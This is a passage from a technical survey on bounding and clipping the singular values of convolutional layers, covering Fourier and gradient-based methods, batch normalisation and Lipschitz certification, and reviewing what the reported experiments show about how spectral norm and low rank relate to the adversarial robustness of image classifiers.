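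The reshaped kernel is part of the layer's matrix, so its spectral norm is never larger than the layer's. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) uses this fact and also reviews an upper bound on the layer's norm, which is at most √(hw) times the reshaped kernel's norm for a kernel of height h and width w. For a 3 × 3 kernel the factor is 3. Capping the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel at 1 in each of ten such layers therefore guarantees a Lipschitz bound of only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for the ten layers together, instead of 1.

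### The Fourier method

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found a fast way to compute all the singular values exactly when the layer uses circular padding. Such a layer can change a wave's strength and position but not its frequency. In the example, the layer multiplies a constant signal by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) by −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and the two waves of intermediate frequency by 2. These factors are the singular values in the table.

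With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix that describes how waves of that frequency pass from the input channels to the output channels. The layer's singular values are the singular values of all these matrices, collected together. For the layer with 16 channels, they can be computed from 1,024 matrices of size 16 × 16 instead of one matrix with 16,384 rows.

To clip a layer at a ceiling c, the method takes five steps:

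1. Extend the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and apply a Fourier transform for each pair of channels.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix for each frequency.
3. Clip the singular values of these matrices at c.
4. Multiply the factors back together and reverse the Fourier transform.
5. Cut the result to the original kernel size.

The first four steps clip the layer exactly, but the new kernel may be as large as the image. With a ceiling of 2, the example's singular values become 2, 2, 2 and 0, and its kernel becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5). **The final cut can push the spectral norm back above the ceiling.** Here it deletes the −0.5, which raises the response to a constant signal from 2 to 2.5.

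Repeating the procedure gives 2.125 and then 2.03. Sedghi and colleagues note that repeating it indefinitely would produce a small kernel with singular values within the ceiling. In practice, one round often came close, so they ran a single round at intervals during training.

Sedghi and colleagues tested clipping with the Fourier method on CIFAR-10, using a 32-layer residual network and clipping every 100 steps. Test error fell from 6.2% to 5.3% with a ceiling of 0.5 and to 5.5% with a ceiling of 1. Clipping the reshaped kernel gave the same best accuracy, at a ceiling of 0.2, so measuring the true singular values did not improve accuracy on unaltered images. The Fourier method was about 25% faster when both methods clipped at every step. They did not test these networks against adversarial attacks, though others later tested the method with AutoAttack.

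The method assumes circular padding and a stride of 1, so the kernel moves one position at a time. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) extends it to larger strides. Most image networks use zero padding, for which the Fourier result is only an approximation and can be too high or too low. In the example, the Fourier result is 4 and the true norm is 3.62. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and a signal of five numbers, the Fourier result is 3.62 and the true norm is 3.73, so a certificate that relied on the Fourier result would be invalid.

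### Clipping through automatic differentiation

*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) uses gradients to find a layer's largest singular values, without using a Fourier transform or building the large matrix. If a layer computes f(x) = Mx + b, then the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² with respect to x is MᵀMx. Standard training software can calculate this gradient for any padding or stride. Repeatedly rescaling the gradient and using it as the next x is power iteration, which gives the largest singular value σ₁ and its right singular vector v₁. The paper's version, PowerQR, uses several perpendicular vectors at once to find several of the largest singular values.

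Gradient descent can clip a layer's largest singular value, σ₁, to c by adjusting the weights until the layer's response to v₁, the corresponding right singular vector, has length c. For an ordinary weight matrix, one full step subtracts (σ₁ − c)u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ is the left singular vector, and this clips σ₁ exactly. For a convolution, the gradient changes only the weights in the kernel, so the kernel keeps its size and doesn't have to be truncated afterwards.

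But each kernel weight acts at every position, so the adjustment also changes other singular values. In the example with a ceiling of 2, the gradient is 2 for each of the three weights, and subtracting a third of the gradient brings the largest singular value down to the ceiling.

| Method | Kernel | Singular values, circular padding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 0 |
| Exact clipping | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
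| Fourier method after one cut | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Gradient adjustment | 0.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 2, 1.33, 1.33, 0.67 |

The gradient method therefore controls the spectral norm of a convolution but does not strictly clip the whole spectrum. Subtracting the full gradient would overshoot and reverse the sign of the response to a constant signal. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that convolutions needed smaller steps to remain stable.

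The FastClip training method runs one round of PowerQR per training step and adjusts the largest singular value every 100 steps. Like the spectral hammer, it targets one singular value at a time and cannot guarantee a bound throughout training.

Unlike four earlier methods, FastClip brought the spectral norm to the target of 1 in all four combinations of padding, stride and kernel size tested on a small network trained on handwritten digits. In larger networks, it kept the spectral norms of the convolutional layers close to 1 and took less time than the more accurate alternatives. In an independent test by Grishina and colleagues on a ResNet-18 classifier, clipping with FastClip every 50 steps raised the time for one pass through the data by 6%, from 141.0 to 149.6 seconds. The Fourier method ran out of memory in the same test.

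### Faster and tighter measurements

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, found that it still underestimated the norm after 100 rounds. Their alternative, Gram iteration, repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the singular values and makes the largest one dominate. The Frobenius norm of the result, once the squaring is undone, is an upper bound on the spectral norm.

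For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the bound starts at 4.61 and falls to 4.07 after one round and 4.002 after two. Delattre and colleagues extend the method to zero padding and prove that it never underestimates the norm, so it is suitable for certificates. When they used it instead of a looser bound to rescale the layers of a small network, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 rose from 62.8% to 63.5%.

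The bound from Grishina and colleagues is faster still because its computing time does not depend on the image size. It is the spectral norm of the kernel, treated as a four-dimensional array, multiplied by √(hw). The bound holds for zero and circular padding, and a modified version covers larger strides. For the 3 × 3 layers of a trained ResNet-18, it was between 1% and 43% above the true norm. Using it as a penalty added about 2% to training time.

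Work in 2025 and 2026 has brought smaller improvements. Van Betteray and colleagues calculate each frequency's matrix directly from the few kernel weights, without a full Fourier transform. Their method was 1.09 times as fast as the older one for 256 × 256 images and 1.44 times as fast for 16,384 × 16,384. It still assumes circular padding, but the error this causes for layers with zero padding became small as images grew from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, however, found that for random kernels the error in the spectral norm grew with the number of channels and the kernel size.

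Boissin and colleagues apply the odd polynomials used for clipping and polar factors directly to convolution kernels. The product WWᵀW becomes three successive convolutions, which expand a 3 × 3 kernel to 7 × 7, so they crop it back to 3 × 3 after every round. They use this method to bring the singular values of Muon's updates close to one, not to clip weights. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy was about the same as with the kernel reshaped into a matrix, and extra rounds sometimes reduced it.

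Other researchers avoid clipping by constructing kernels whose singular values are all 1. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) does this for several kinds of convolution, including those with larger strides. *Orthogonium* (2026) is a software library of such layers, and it checks them by decomposing the full matrix for small inputs.

### How batch normalisation restores the amplification

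Batch normalisation usually follows a convolution. After training, it multiplies each channel by γ/√(variance + ε), where γ is a learned factor and ε a small constant, and adds a constant. This multiplication can cancel a reduction in the scale of the weights. That probably helps explain why test error in the experiment by Sedghi and colleagues rose only to 6.7% even with a ceiling of 0.1 on the singular values.

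Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that, as they lowered the limit on a convolution's spectral norm in a small network, the spectral norm of the batch normalisation rose, so the norm of the two together fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 with every convolution clipped to 1, some pairs of convolution and batch normalisation still had norms far above 1.

Clipping the batch normalisation separately from the convolution bounds the pair, but it can weaken the network unnecessarily. Suppose a convolution multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 1 and 10. Together they multiply both channels by 1, so the pair already meets a limit of 1. Clipping the batch normalisation to 1 would make the pair multiply the second channel by 0.1, without reducing the worst-case stretch.

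FastClip can instead treat the convolution and batch normalisation as a single linear function and clip their combined norm. In the ResNet-18, the combined norms moved towards 1, while the norms of batch normalisation alone reached up to about ten times the target.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks with a ceiling of 1. The attacks were PGD, with 50 steps and a size limit of 0.02, and Carlini–Wagner (CW), which searches for a small change that causes a misclassification. The Fourier rows use the version for larger strides.

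| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Fourier method | 94.2% | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| FastClip | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| FastClip, batch normalisation clipped separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| FastClip, both clipped together | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Fourier method, no batch normalisation | 68.3% | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| FastClip, no batch normalisation | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

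With batch normalisation, clipping hardly changed accuracy under PGD. Clipping the two operations together improved accuracy under CW by 9.5 percentage points over plain FastClip and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. Removing batch normalisation improved accuracy much more under both attacks, but DLA, a more complex network, failed to train without it.

The comparison lacks an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so it cannot show how much of the largest gain came from clipping. Earlier studies had linked batch normalisation to adversarial vulnerability. The PGD attack also seems weak, since the unprotected network still classified 22% of the altered images correctly. Large class scores may have weakened the gradients that the attack uses.

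## Do smaller singular values make a network harder to attack?

Smaller singular values sometimes make a network harder to attack, but not reliably. Lowering the singular values of every layer lowers an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change to its input. But an attack's success depends on how much the network amplifies changes near the image being attacked, and on how far the class scores must move before the prediction changes. A regulariser can lower the limit a lot without affecting either.

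### From layer norms to robust accuracy

The argument for small singular values has three steps:

1. Smaller spectral norms in the layers give the network a smaller global Lipschitz constant.
2. A smaller global constant gives smaller local constants around real images.
3. Smaller local constants leave fewer images that an attack can push into another class.

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, dispute the links between layer norms, the global Lipschitz constant and local Lipschitz constants. The product of the layer norms is only an upper bound on the global constant, which may be far smaller. Take a network with one input and three layers whose weights are 1,000, −1,000 and 1,000, with a ReLU after each of the first two. The first ReLU gives a number that is zero or positive, the second weight makes it zero or negative, and the second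 ReLU turns it into zero. The output never changes, so the Lipschitz constant is 0, although the product of the norms is a billion. Shrinking the weights to 1, −1 and 1 lowers the bound to 1 but does not change the function. Liang and Huang prove that layer norms can be arbitrarily large in a network whose Lipschitz constant is 0.

The global Lipschitz constant may come from a region that contains no data. Suppose all inputs of one class are at or below 0 and all inputs of the other are at or above 1. A score that stays at 0 up to 0.49, rises linearly to 1 at 0.51 and then stays at 1 has a maximum slope of 50. If the decision threshold is a score of 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the prediction for any of these inputs. A score equal to the input has a slope of only 1 and makes the same decisions. Reducing the Lipschitz constant from 50 to 1 therefore adds no robustness, although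 it raises the certified radius for an input at 0 from 0.01 to 0.5.

Liang and Huang prove a general version of this. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some neural network classifies every input correctly under every change of size ε. Such a network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They cite evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for the usual attack sizes. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training finds such networks.

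The last step fails when the margin shrinks along with the sensitivity, as it does when we rescale a network's scores.

None of this contradicts the margin certificate. But most regularisers only reduce the bound, and reducing it from a billion to a million still guarantees no useful robustness.

### Clipping and decay under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and a small RegNet. They compared three kinds of regulariser, each at four strengths:

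- ordinary weight decay, with strengths from 0.00001 to 0.01
- clipping with the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues, with ceilings from 2 down to 0.5
- *norm decay*, their own method, which penalises either the largest column sum (the ℓ1 version) or the largest row sum (the ℓ∞ version) of absolute values in each layer's matrix.

The largest row sum is the most that any single output can change when every input changes by at most 1, so it suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel. For a convolution, it is also much faster to compute than the spectral norm.

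Under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel, every network misclassified almost every image, so none of the regularisers protects against attacks of the usual size. Liang and Huang therefore compared the methods at 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first at each method's strongest setting and then at the best of its four settings.

| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay | Clipping | Norm decay (ℓ1) | Norm decay (ℓ∞) |
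|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 / 60.6 | 48.8 / 56.7 | 56.5 / 62.5 | 56.9 / 60.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 / 40.9 | 35.2 / 43.2 | 24.5 / 38.3 | 20.0 / 38.9 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 / 37.0 | 30.5 / 37.4 | 33.6 / 38.2 | 28.6 / 37.6 |
| RegNet | 34.8 | 23.7 / 31.0 | 27.7 / 29.0 | 29.2 / 34.3 | 23.2 / 30.6 |

At its strongest setting, every method lowered robust accuracy in every network. Clipping at 0.5, for example, lowered VGG's from 60.2% to 48.8%. Milder settings gave mixed results. Clipping at 1.5 raised ResNet's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%, the largest gain in the experiment, but no clipping threshold helped VGG, and no method helped RegNet at any setting. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of regulariser, since an unregularised VGG beat every version of the other three networks by at least 17 percentage points.

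Accuracy on unaltered images mostly moved in the opposite direction to robust accuracy. The strongest weight decay raised it by 1.1 to 1.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 to 12.2. Liang and Huang suggest that a constrained network has fewer ways to fit the training data, so staying accurate makes it somewhat less smooth around the images. This is plausible, but they did not measure the local Lipschitz constants that would confirm it. They also give only one figure for each setting, so gains of one or two points may be due to chance, especially when they are the best of four.

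They then trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training, which made the networks far more robust, and measured the layers' largest row sums. These sums were about as large as in the ordinary networks, and clearly larger for ResNet and SENet, so a network can evidently become robust without small layer norms.

This experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison of clipping and decay under a strong attack, and it gives no consistent ranking. Clipping is the best regulariser for ResNet and norm decay is the best for the other three networks, although for RegNet even norm decay does worse than no regularisation. The experiment does not include a nuclear-norm penalty.

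### Why the result is hard to interpret

The attack limits the change to each pixel separately, whereas singular values govern changes in Euclidean length. A change of 1/255 per pixel has a Euclidean length of at most about 0.22, and a network with a small enough Lipschitz bound and a good margin would resist it. The mismatch therefore does not fully explain the regularisers' poor results, though they might rank differently under a Euclidean attack. The comparison with adversarially trained networks has a similar weakness, because row sums and singular values can differ a lot: a single row of 100 ones has a row sum of 100 and a spectral norm of 10.

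A bigger problem is that the regularisers may not have limited the networks' overall amplification. Norm decay and clipping act on convolutional and fully connected layers, but ResNet, SENet and RegNet normally have batch normalisation after their convolutions, which can restore the amplification. The VGG results hint at this too. Eleven layers with spectral norms of 0.5 would shrink the distance between any two images by a factor of at least 2,048. The scores would then hardly differ between images, and the training loss could barely fall. But the clipped network reached 87.6% accuracy on unaltered images, so something must have restored the scale. Some layers in these networks also have a stride above 1, which the original Fourier method does not cover.

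The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding these regularisers to a standard image classifier cannot be relied on to make it robust. It is weaker evidence about networks whose amplification is actually low. The capped network of Newhouse and colleagues had no such loophole, and it held up better than its baseline under large changes. In the FastClip experiments, the clipped networks without batch normalisation resisted attacks best.

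### Penalising sensitivity where the data are

If the local constants are what matter, we can penalise them directly. Roth and colleagues tried this on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They compared Yoshida and Miyato's layer-by-layer penalty with data-dependent spectral norm regularisation, which penalises the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian at each training image. They also trained a network on adversarial examples, and chose the strength of both penalties so that accuracy on unaltered images fell by about as much as it did with adversarial training.

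| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Singular values of the Jacobian | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | large | low |
| Layer-by-layer penalty | 81.5% | almost unchanged | little better than standard |
| Jacobian penalty | 84.6% | much smaller | same as adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | much smaller | high |

The layer-by-layer penalty lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and added almost no robustness. Roth and colleagues computed the Jacobian's whole spectrum at 200 test images and found that this penalty had hardly changed it. More rounds of power iteration made no difference, so a poor estimate of the spectral norm was not the cause. They also found that adversarial changes lined up closely with the Jacobian's strongest input directions, so the singular values that matter to an attacker are those of the Jacobian near the image,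 not those of the separate weight matrices.

These networks also use batch normalisation, so the layer-by-layer penalty may again have failed partly because normalisation undid it. The attack was ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack, although Roth and colleagues report that more steps did not change their conclusions.

#### Why the two methods match

Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty gave such similar results because, under certain conditions, they are the same method. A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so for small changes δ

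F(x + δ) = F(x) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian at the image x. Among all changes of length ε, the one that moves the scores furthest is ε times the strongest input direction of J, and it moves them by εσ₁(J). If J has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the scores can move by at most 0.4. Training the network to keep this worst movement small therefore penalises σ₁(J) at every training image.

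PGD even finds the worst change in the same way as power iteration. Its forward pass through the network multiplies the current change by J, and its backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Roth and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide exactly if:

- the allowed changes are so small that no ReLU switches
- the attack maximises the distance between the scores of the original and the altered image, rather than the usual classification loss
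- each PGD step is so large that it overrides the previous steps before PGD pulls the result back within the limit.

The proof also covers attacks that limit each pixel, with a different matrix norm in place of the spectral norm.

Practical adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. In the experiment, it used the classification loss, finite steps and changes of length up to 1.75. Roth and colleagues argue that the match still holds approximately because both methods make the network nearly linear around the data. They measured this near-linearity out to roughly the size of change used in training. Neither method had this effect away from the data. The theory also suggests why training on FGSM examples protects poorly against stronger attacks. FGSM takes one gradient step, which amounts to one round of power iteration and often misses the strongest direction.

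The Jacobian penalty is slow to compute because the Jacobian differs from image to image. With ten rounds of power iteration, the penalty takes as long as adversarial training.

#### The exact penalty of 2022

Johansson and colleagues found that one round was accurate enough for their version. They send a random vector forward through the network, with the biases removed and every ReLU fixed in the state it had for the image, then send the result backward. They treat the batch-normalisation mean and variance as constants during this calculation. The method was slower than the layer-by-layer penalty on large batches but about a hundred times as fast as computing the spectral norm from the full Jacobian.

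The robustness tests used LeNet, a small five-layer network, on images of handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and of clothing (FashionMNIST). The attacks were PGD, a variant of it, and Square, which needs no gradients, all with changes of up to 32/255 per pixel. The exact penalty lost the least accuracy under both gradient attacks on KMNIST, but no method was best in every test. The layer-by-layer penalty and a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm each came first in at least one test, and weight decay was the only method that never did.

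The layer-by-layer penalty therefore did much better here than in Roth and colleagues' experiments. This could be because LeNet has few layers, which makes the product of their norms a tighter bound, or because it has no batch normalisation to undo the penalty.

Johansson and colleagues also measured the distance from each image to the nearest change of class in random directions. This distance was a poor guide to robustness. Networks trained with weight decay on KMNIST had long distances but were still weak under attack, as we would expect if the dangerous directions are rare.

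### Networks built to earn certificates

Researchers who work on certified robustness accept that shrinking layer norms is not enough. They also design networks with a Lipschitz bound that is small and reasonably tight, and train them to have a large margin. Most use layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

Many of these layers are orthogonal, so all their singular values equal 1. Capping the singular values at 1 would also satisfy the bound, but a signal in a direction with singular value 0.5 would shrink to less than a thousandth of its size after ten such layers. The network could not then build up a margin from it, because no later layer may amplify it. A square orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that one with fewer outputs than inputs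 still has to send some directions to zero.

A common loss for increasing the margin is max(0, √2 × L × ε − margin), where L is the Lipschitz bound, ε is the desired radius, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. With L = 1 and ε = 0.141, the loss is zero when the margin is at least 0.2. An image with zero loss is correctly classified and certified at that radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified the same image to a radius of 0.24.

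A Lipschitz constant of 1 is only a convention, since the scale of the loss matters just as much. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained networks with different Lipschitz constants on the same loss. The network with a constant of about 32 had confidence levels that best matched its accuracy, and it was much more accurate than the network with a constant of 1. Rescaling the latter's scores after training would not have closed the accuracy gap. A limit tuned for one loss may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

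#### Current results

The best certified results on CIFAR-10 come from *LipNeXt* by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who keep the network's weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when transposed), and this exponential is always orthogonal. To save time, they approximate the exponential with a few terms of its series, and once per pass through the data they replace each matrix with its polar factor to remove the accumulated error. The network shifts some features by one pixel and mixes them with an orthogonal matrix instead of using convolutions.

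The table compares it with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025), an orthogonal design, and AOL (Prach and Lampert, 2022), a nearly orthogonal one. The networks in the last three rows were also trained on artificial images from a generative model. One of these three has no orthogonal layers but includes its Lipschitz bound as a penalty in the loss. All radii are Euclidean, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
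|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Lipschitz penalty, generated images | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The penalty came within half a point of BRONet in every column. A penalty on singular values can therefore work about as well as strict orthogonality if training also rewards margin. Extra data helped more than the choice of layer, adding 8 to 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy.

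We can compare these guarantees with Liang and Huang's attack results, because no change of 1/255 per pixel is longer than 0.22. Every image that LipNeXt certifies at 0.282 is safe from all such changes, so LipNeXt's robust accuracy against them is at least 68.6%. The best of Liang and Huang's networks reached 62.5% under AutoAttack, which may be an overestimate. Without generated images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 59.2%, about the same as the plain VGG under attack and far above the other three plain networks. The architectures and training methods differ too much to attribute these differences to singular values alone, but the results show that tightly controlling singular values is compatible with robustness at this scale.

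The guarantees are weaker on ImageNet. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of test images at a radius of 0.141, and a version trained for larger changes certified 22.4% at a radius of 1.

Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found flaws in one published certification program. Because of these flaws, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, which makes its guarantee depend on rounding throughout the calculation.

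Adversarial training still does better against larger changes, though without a guarantee. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. They do not state the size of the attack, but the standard test allows changes of 8/255 per pixel, or a length of up to 1.74, which is four times the largest radius in the table. Networks built for small certified radii may offer little protection at that distance. When Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on BCOP, a network with orthogonal convolutions from 2019, 8.4% of its predictions were still correct, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

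## Does low rank make a network more robust or less?

Most networks with strong certificates keep their singular values at or near 1. Nuclear-norm penalties and low-rank factorisation instead keep a few large singular values and remove the rest. In experiments, some networks became harder to attack as their rank fell, while others became much easier to attack. The experiments lowered rank in different ways and tested robustness to different disturbances.

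### Directions that carry no data

The argument for low rank is that real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but the corner pixels are almost always black and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A classifier may still respond to changes that never occur in real images, and an attacker can exploit that response. If a low-rank weight matrix ignores those changes, the network classifies real images as before and the attacker has fewer options.

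Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for binary linear classifiers. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs and predicts a class from its sign. Suppose that all the data lie in a subspace, and let w be the vector of weights and Q the matrix that projects vectors onto that subspace. Replacing w with Qw leaves the weighted sum unchanged for every data point, because w and Qw differ only in directions in which the data have no component.

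An attacker who can change each coordinate of an input by up to ε can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the data lie along the first of two coordinates and the weights are w = (1, 3). The point (1, 0) has a score of 1, and changing each coordinate by 0.25 can reduce it to 0, since 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1. Projecting w onto the first coordinate gives (1, 0), so the attacker now needs a change of 1, four times as large.

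The theorem requires that projection not raise the *effective sparsity* of w, which is the sum of its absolute weights divided by its Euclidean length. Projection never lengthens w, so if this ratio does not rise, neither does the sum. When the condition fails, projection can make the classifier less robust. For example, if the data lie along (2, 1, 1) and w = (1, 0, 0), projection gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.33). The sum rises from 1 to 1.33, so the same attack moves the score a third further. The condition is unnecessary for attacks limited in Euclidean length, because they move the score by ε times the length of w.

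The theorem supports removing directions without data, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty removes directions in which the weights are weak, some of which may be useful. In the linear case, ordinary weight decay also removes directions without data. The gradient of the loss is a combination of training inputs, so it never changes the part of w outside the data's subspace, and decay shrinks that part towards zero.

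### Rank and sparsity penalties in small networks

Langenberg and colleagues tested two small networks. A fully connected network with five hidden layers of 20 units classified MNIST digits, and a convolutional network classified Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The attacks, which included FGSM and PGD, changed each pixel by up to 0.05. The *fooling ratio* is the share of correctly classified images that an attack pushes into another class. After ordinary training, it was just below 100% for both networks.

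Further training on adversarial examples lowered the fooling ratios substantially. It also lowered the rank of some weight matrices, most clearly the first one in the fully connected network. In the convolutional network, the rank of the second layer fell only slightly. Langenberg and colleagues measure rank as the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm, and this ratio is the square root of the Hoyer penalty. They call it effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based effective rank. For the matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, their measure gives 1.63 and the entropy-based one gives 3.12.

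They then tried to get the same robustness without adversarial training, by penalising the nuclear norm and the sum of the absolute weights (a sparsity penalty). Fooling ratios fell considerably but stayed higher than with adversarial training. Most runs combined the two penalties, and the sparsity penalty lowered rank even by itself, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The clearest evidence about rank comes from the convolutional network. Strengthening the nuclear-norm penalty on its second layer, with the sparsity penalty held fixed, made the network more robust but less accurate.

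| Training method, Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 89.2% |
| Sparsity and nuclear-norm penalty, strength 0.05 | 86.2% |
| Sparsity and nuclear-norm penalty, strength 0.1 | 86.1% |
| Sparsity and nuclear-norm penalty, strength 0.5 | 84.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.4% |

Adversarial training therefore gave more robustness for a similar or smaller loss of accuracy. The fooling ratio may also make the penalties look more effective than they are, because it ignores images that the network already gets wrong. A less accurate network may be left with the easier images.

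Both penalties also shrink the weights, so the lower rank may not explain the improvement. In the fully connected network, shrinking a layer's weights changes the function the network computes and doesn't just rescale the layer's output, because the hidden units apply the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs.

### Stable rank and random noise

Sanyal and colleagues proposed *stable rank normalisation*, which lowers a matrix's stable rank to a chosen value while changing the matrix as little as possible in Frobenius norm. One version keeps the largest singular value and multiplies all the others by the same factor. Lowering the running example's stable rank from 1.33 to 1.1 requires a factor of 0.55, which changes the singular values to 4, 1.10, 0.55 and 0.28.

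Their own example is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has three singular values of 1 and a stable rank of 3. There are several ways to lower its stable rank to 2:

| Method | Singular values | Frobenius distance from the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one direction | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Keep one value and shrink the others | 1, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Raise one value and shrink the others | 1.21, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.29 |

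The second and third methods keep every direction but make a flat spectrum uneven. The third is the closest to the original matrix, but it raises the worst-case stretch by 21%.

Lowering a layer's stable rank can make it less sensitive to random noise. Suppose each coordinate of an input x receives independent noise with standard deviation ‖x‖, the length of x. On average, the squared length of the noise in the output is ‖x‖² times the squared Frobenius norm of the weight matrix. The squared length of the signal is at most ‖x‖² times the squared spectral norm. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore at least the stable rank. Lowering the stable rank lowers this minimum, although the actual ratio can stay above it.

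Low rank's advantage against random noise does not carry over to attacks. Compare a matrix with singular values 4, 0, 0 and 0 to one with 2, 2, 2 and 2. Both have a Frobenius norm of 4 and typically stretch random noise by a factor of 2. The first matrix stretches a signal along its first singular direction by a factor of 4, while the second stretches it by 2, so the noise is half as strong relative to the signal in the first. An attack along the same direction is stretched as much as the signal by both matrices. The low-rank matrix therefore gives no extra protection relative to the signal, and in absolute terms it amplifies the attack twice as much as the other matrix does.

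Sanyal and colleagues tested the method on a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Lowering the stable rank to 30% of its original value made the network much less sensitive to random noise than spectral normalisation did, even though both methods gave the same Lipschitz bound. Test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 71.5% for spectral normalisation and 72.4% for ordinary training. Lowering stable rank also reduced the network's sensitivity around real data. This result is more relevant to adversarial attacks than the random-noise result, but it was measured without attacking the network.

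### The same total weight in fewer directions

The case against low rank follows from the definition of stable rank, which we can rearrange as

spectral norm = Frobenius norm / √(stable rank)

If the Frobenius norm stays the same, a lower stable rank means a larger spectral norm. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that compressible networks are easier to attack for this reason. The norm of their weights is concentrated in a few directions, and the network amplifies any disturbance that lines up with them.

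Their first test used a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained on MNIST with a nuclear-norm penalty. After each step, they rescaled the first weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm so that shrinking the weights could not lower the penalty. Stronger penalties made the network easier to compress but sharply lowered its accuracy under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. The adversarial changes also aligned more closely with the matrix's strongest directions and had a larger effect on the hidden layer relative to the original image. Both results support the proposed explanation.

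With the Frobenius norm fixed, lowering the nuclear norm also lowers the ratio that Langenberg and colleagues used to measure rank. By that measure, rank therefore fell in both experiments, but robustness rose in one and fell in the other.

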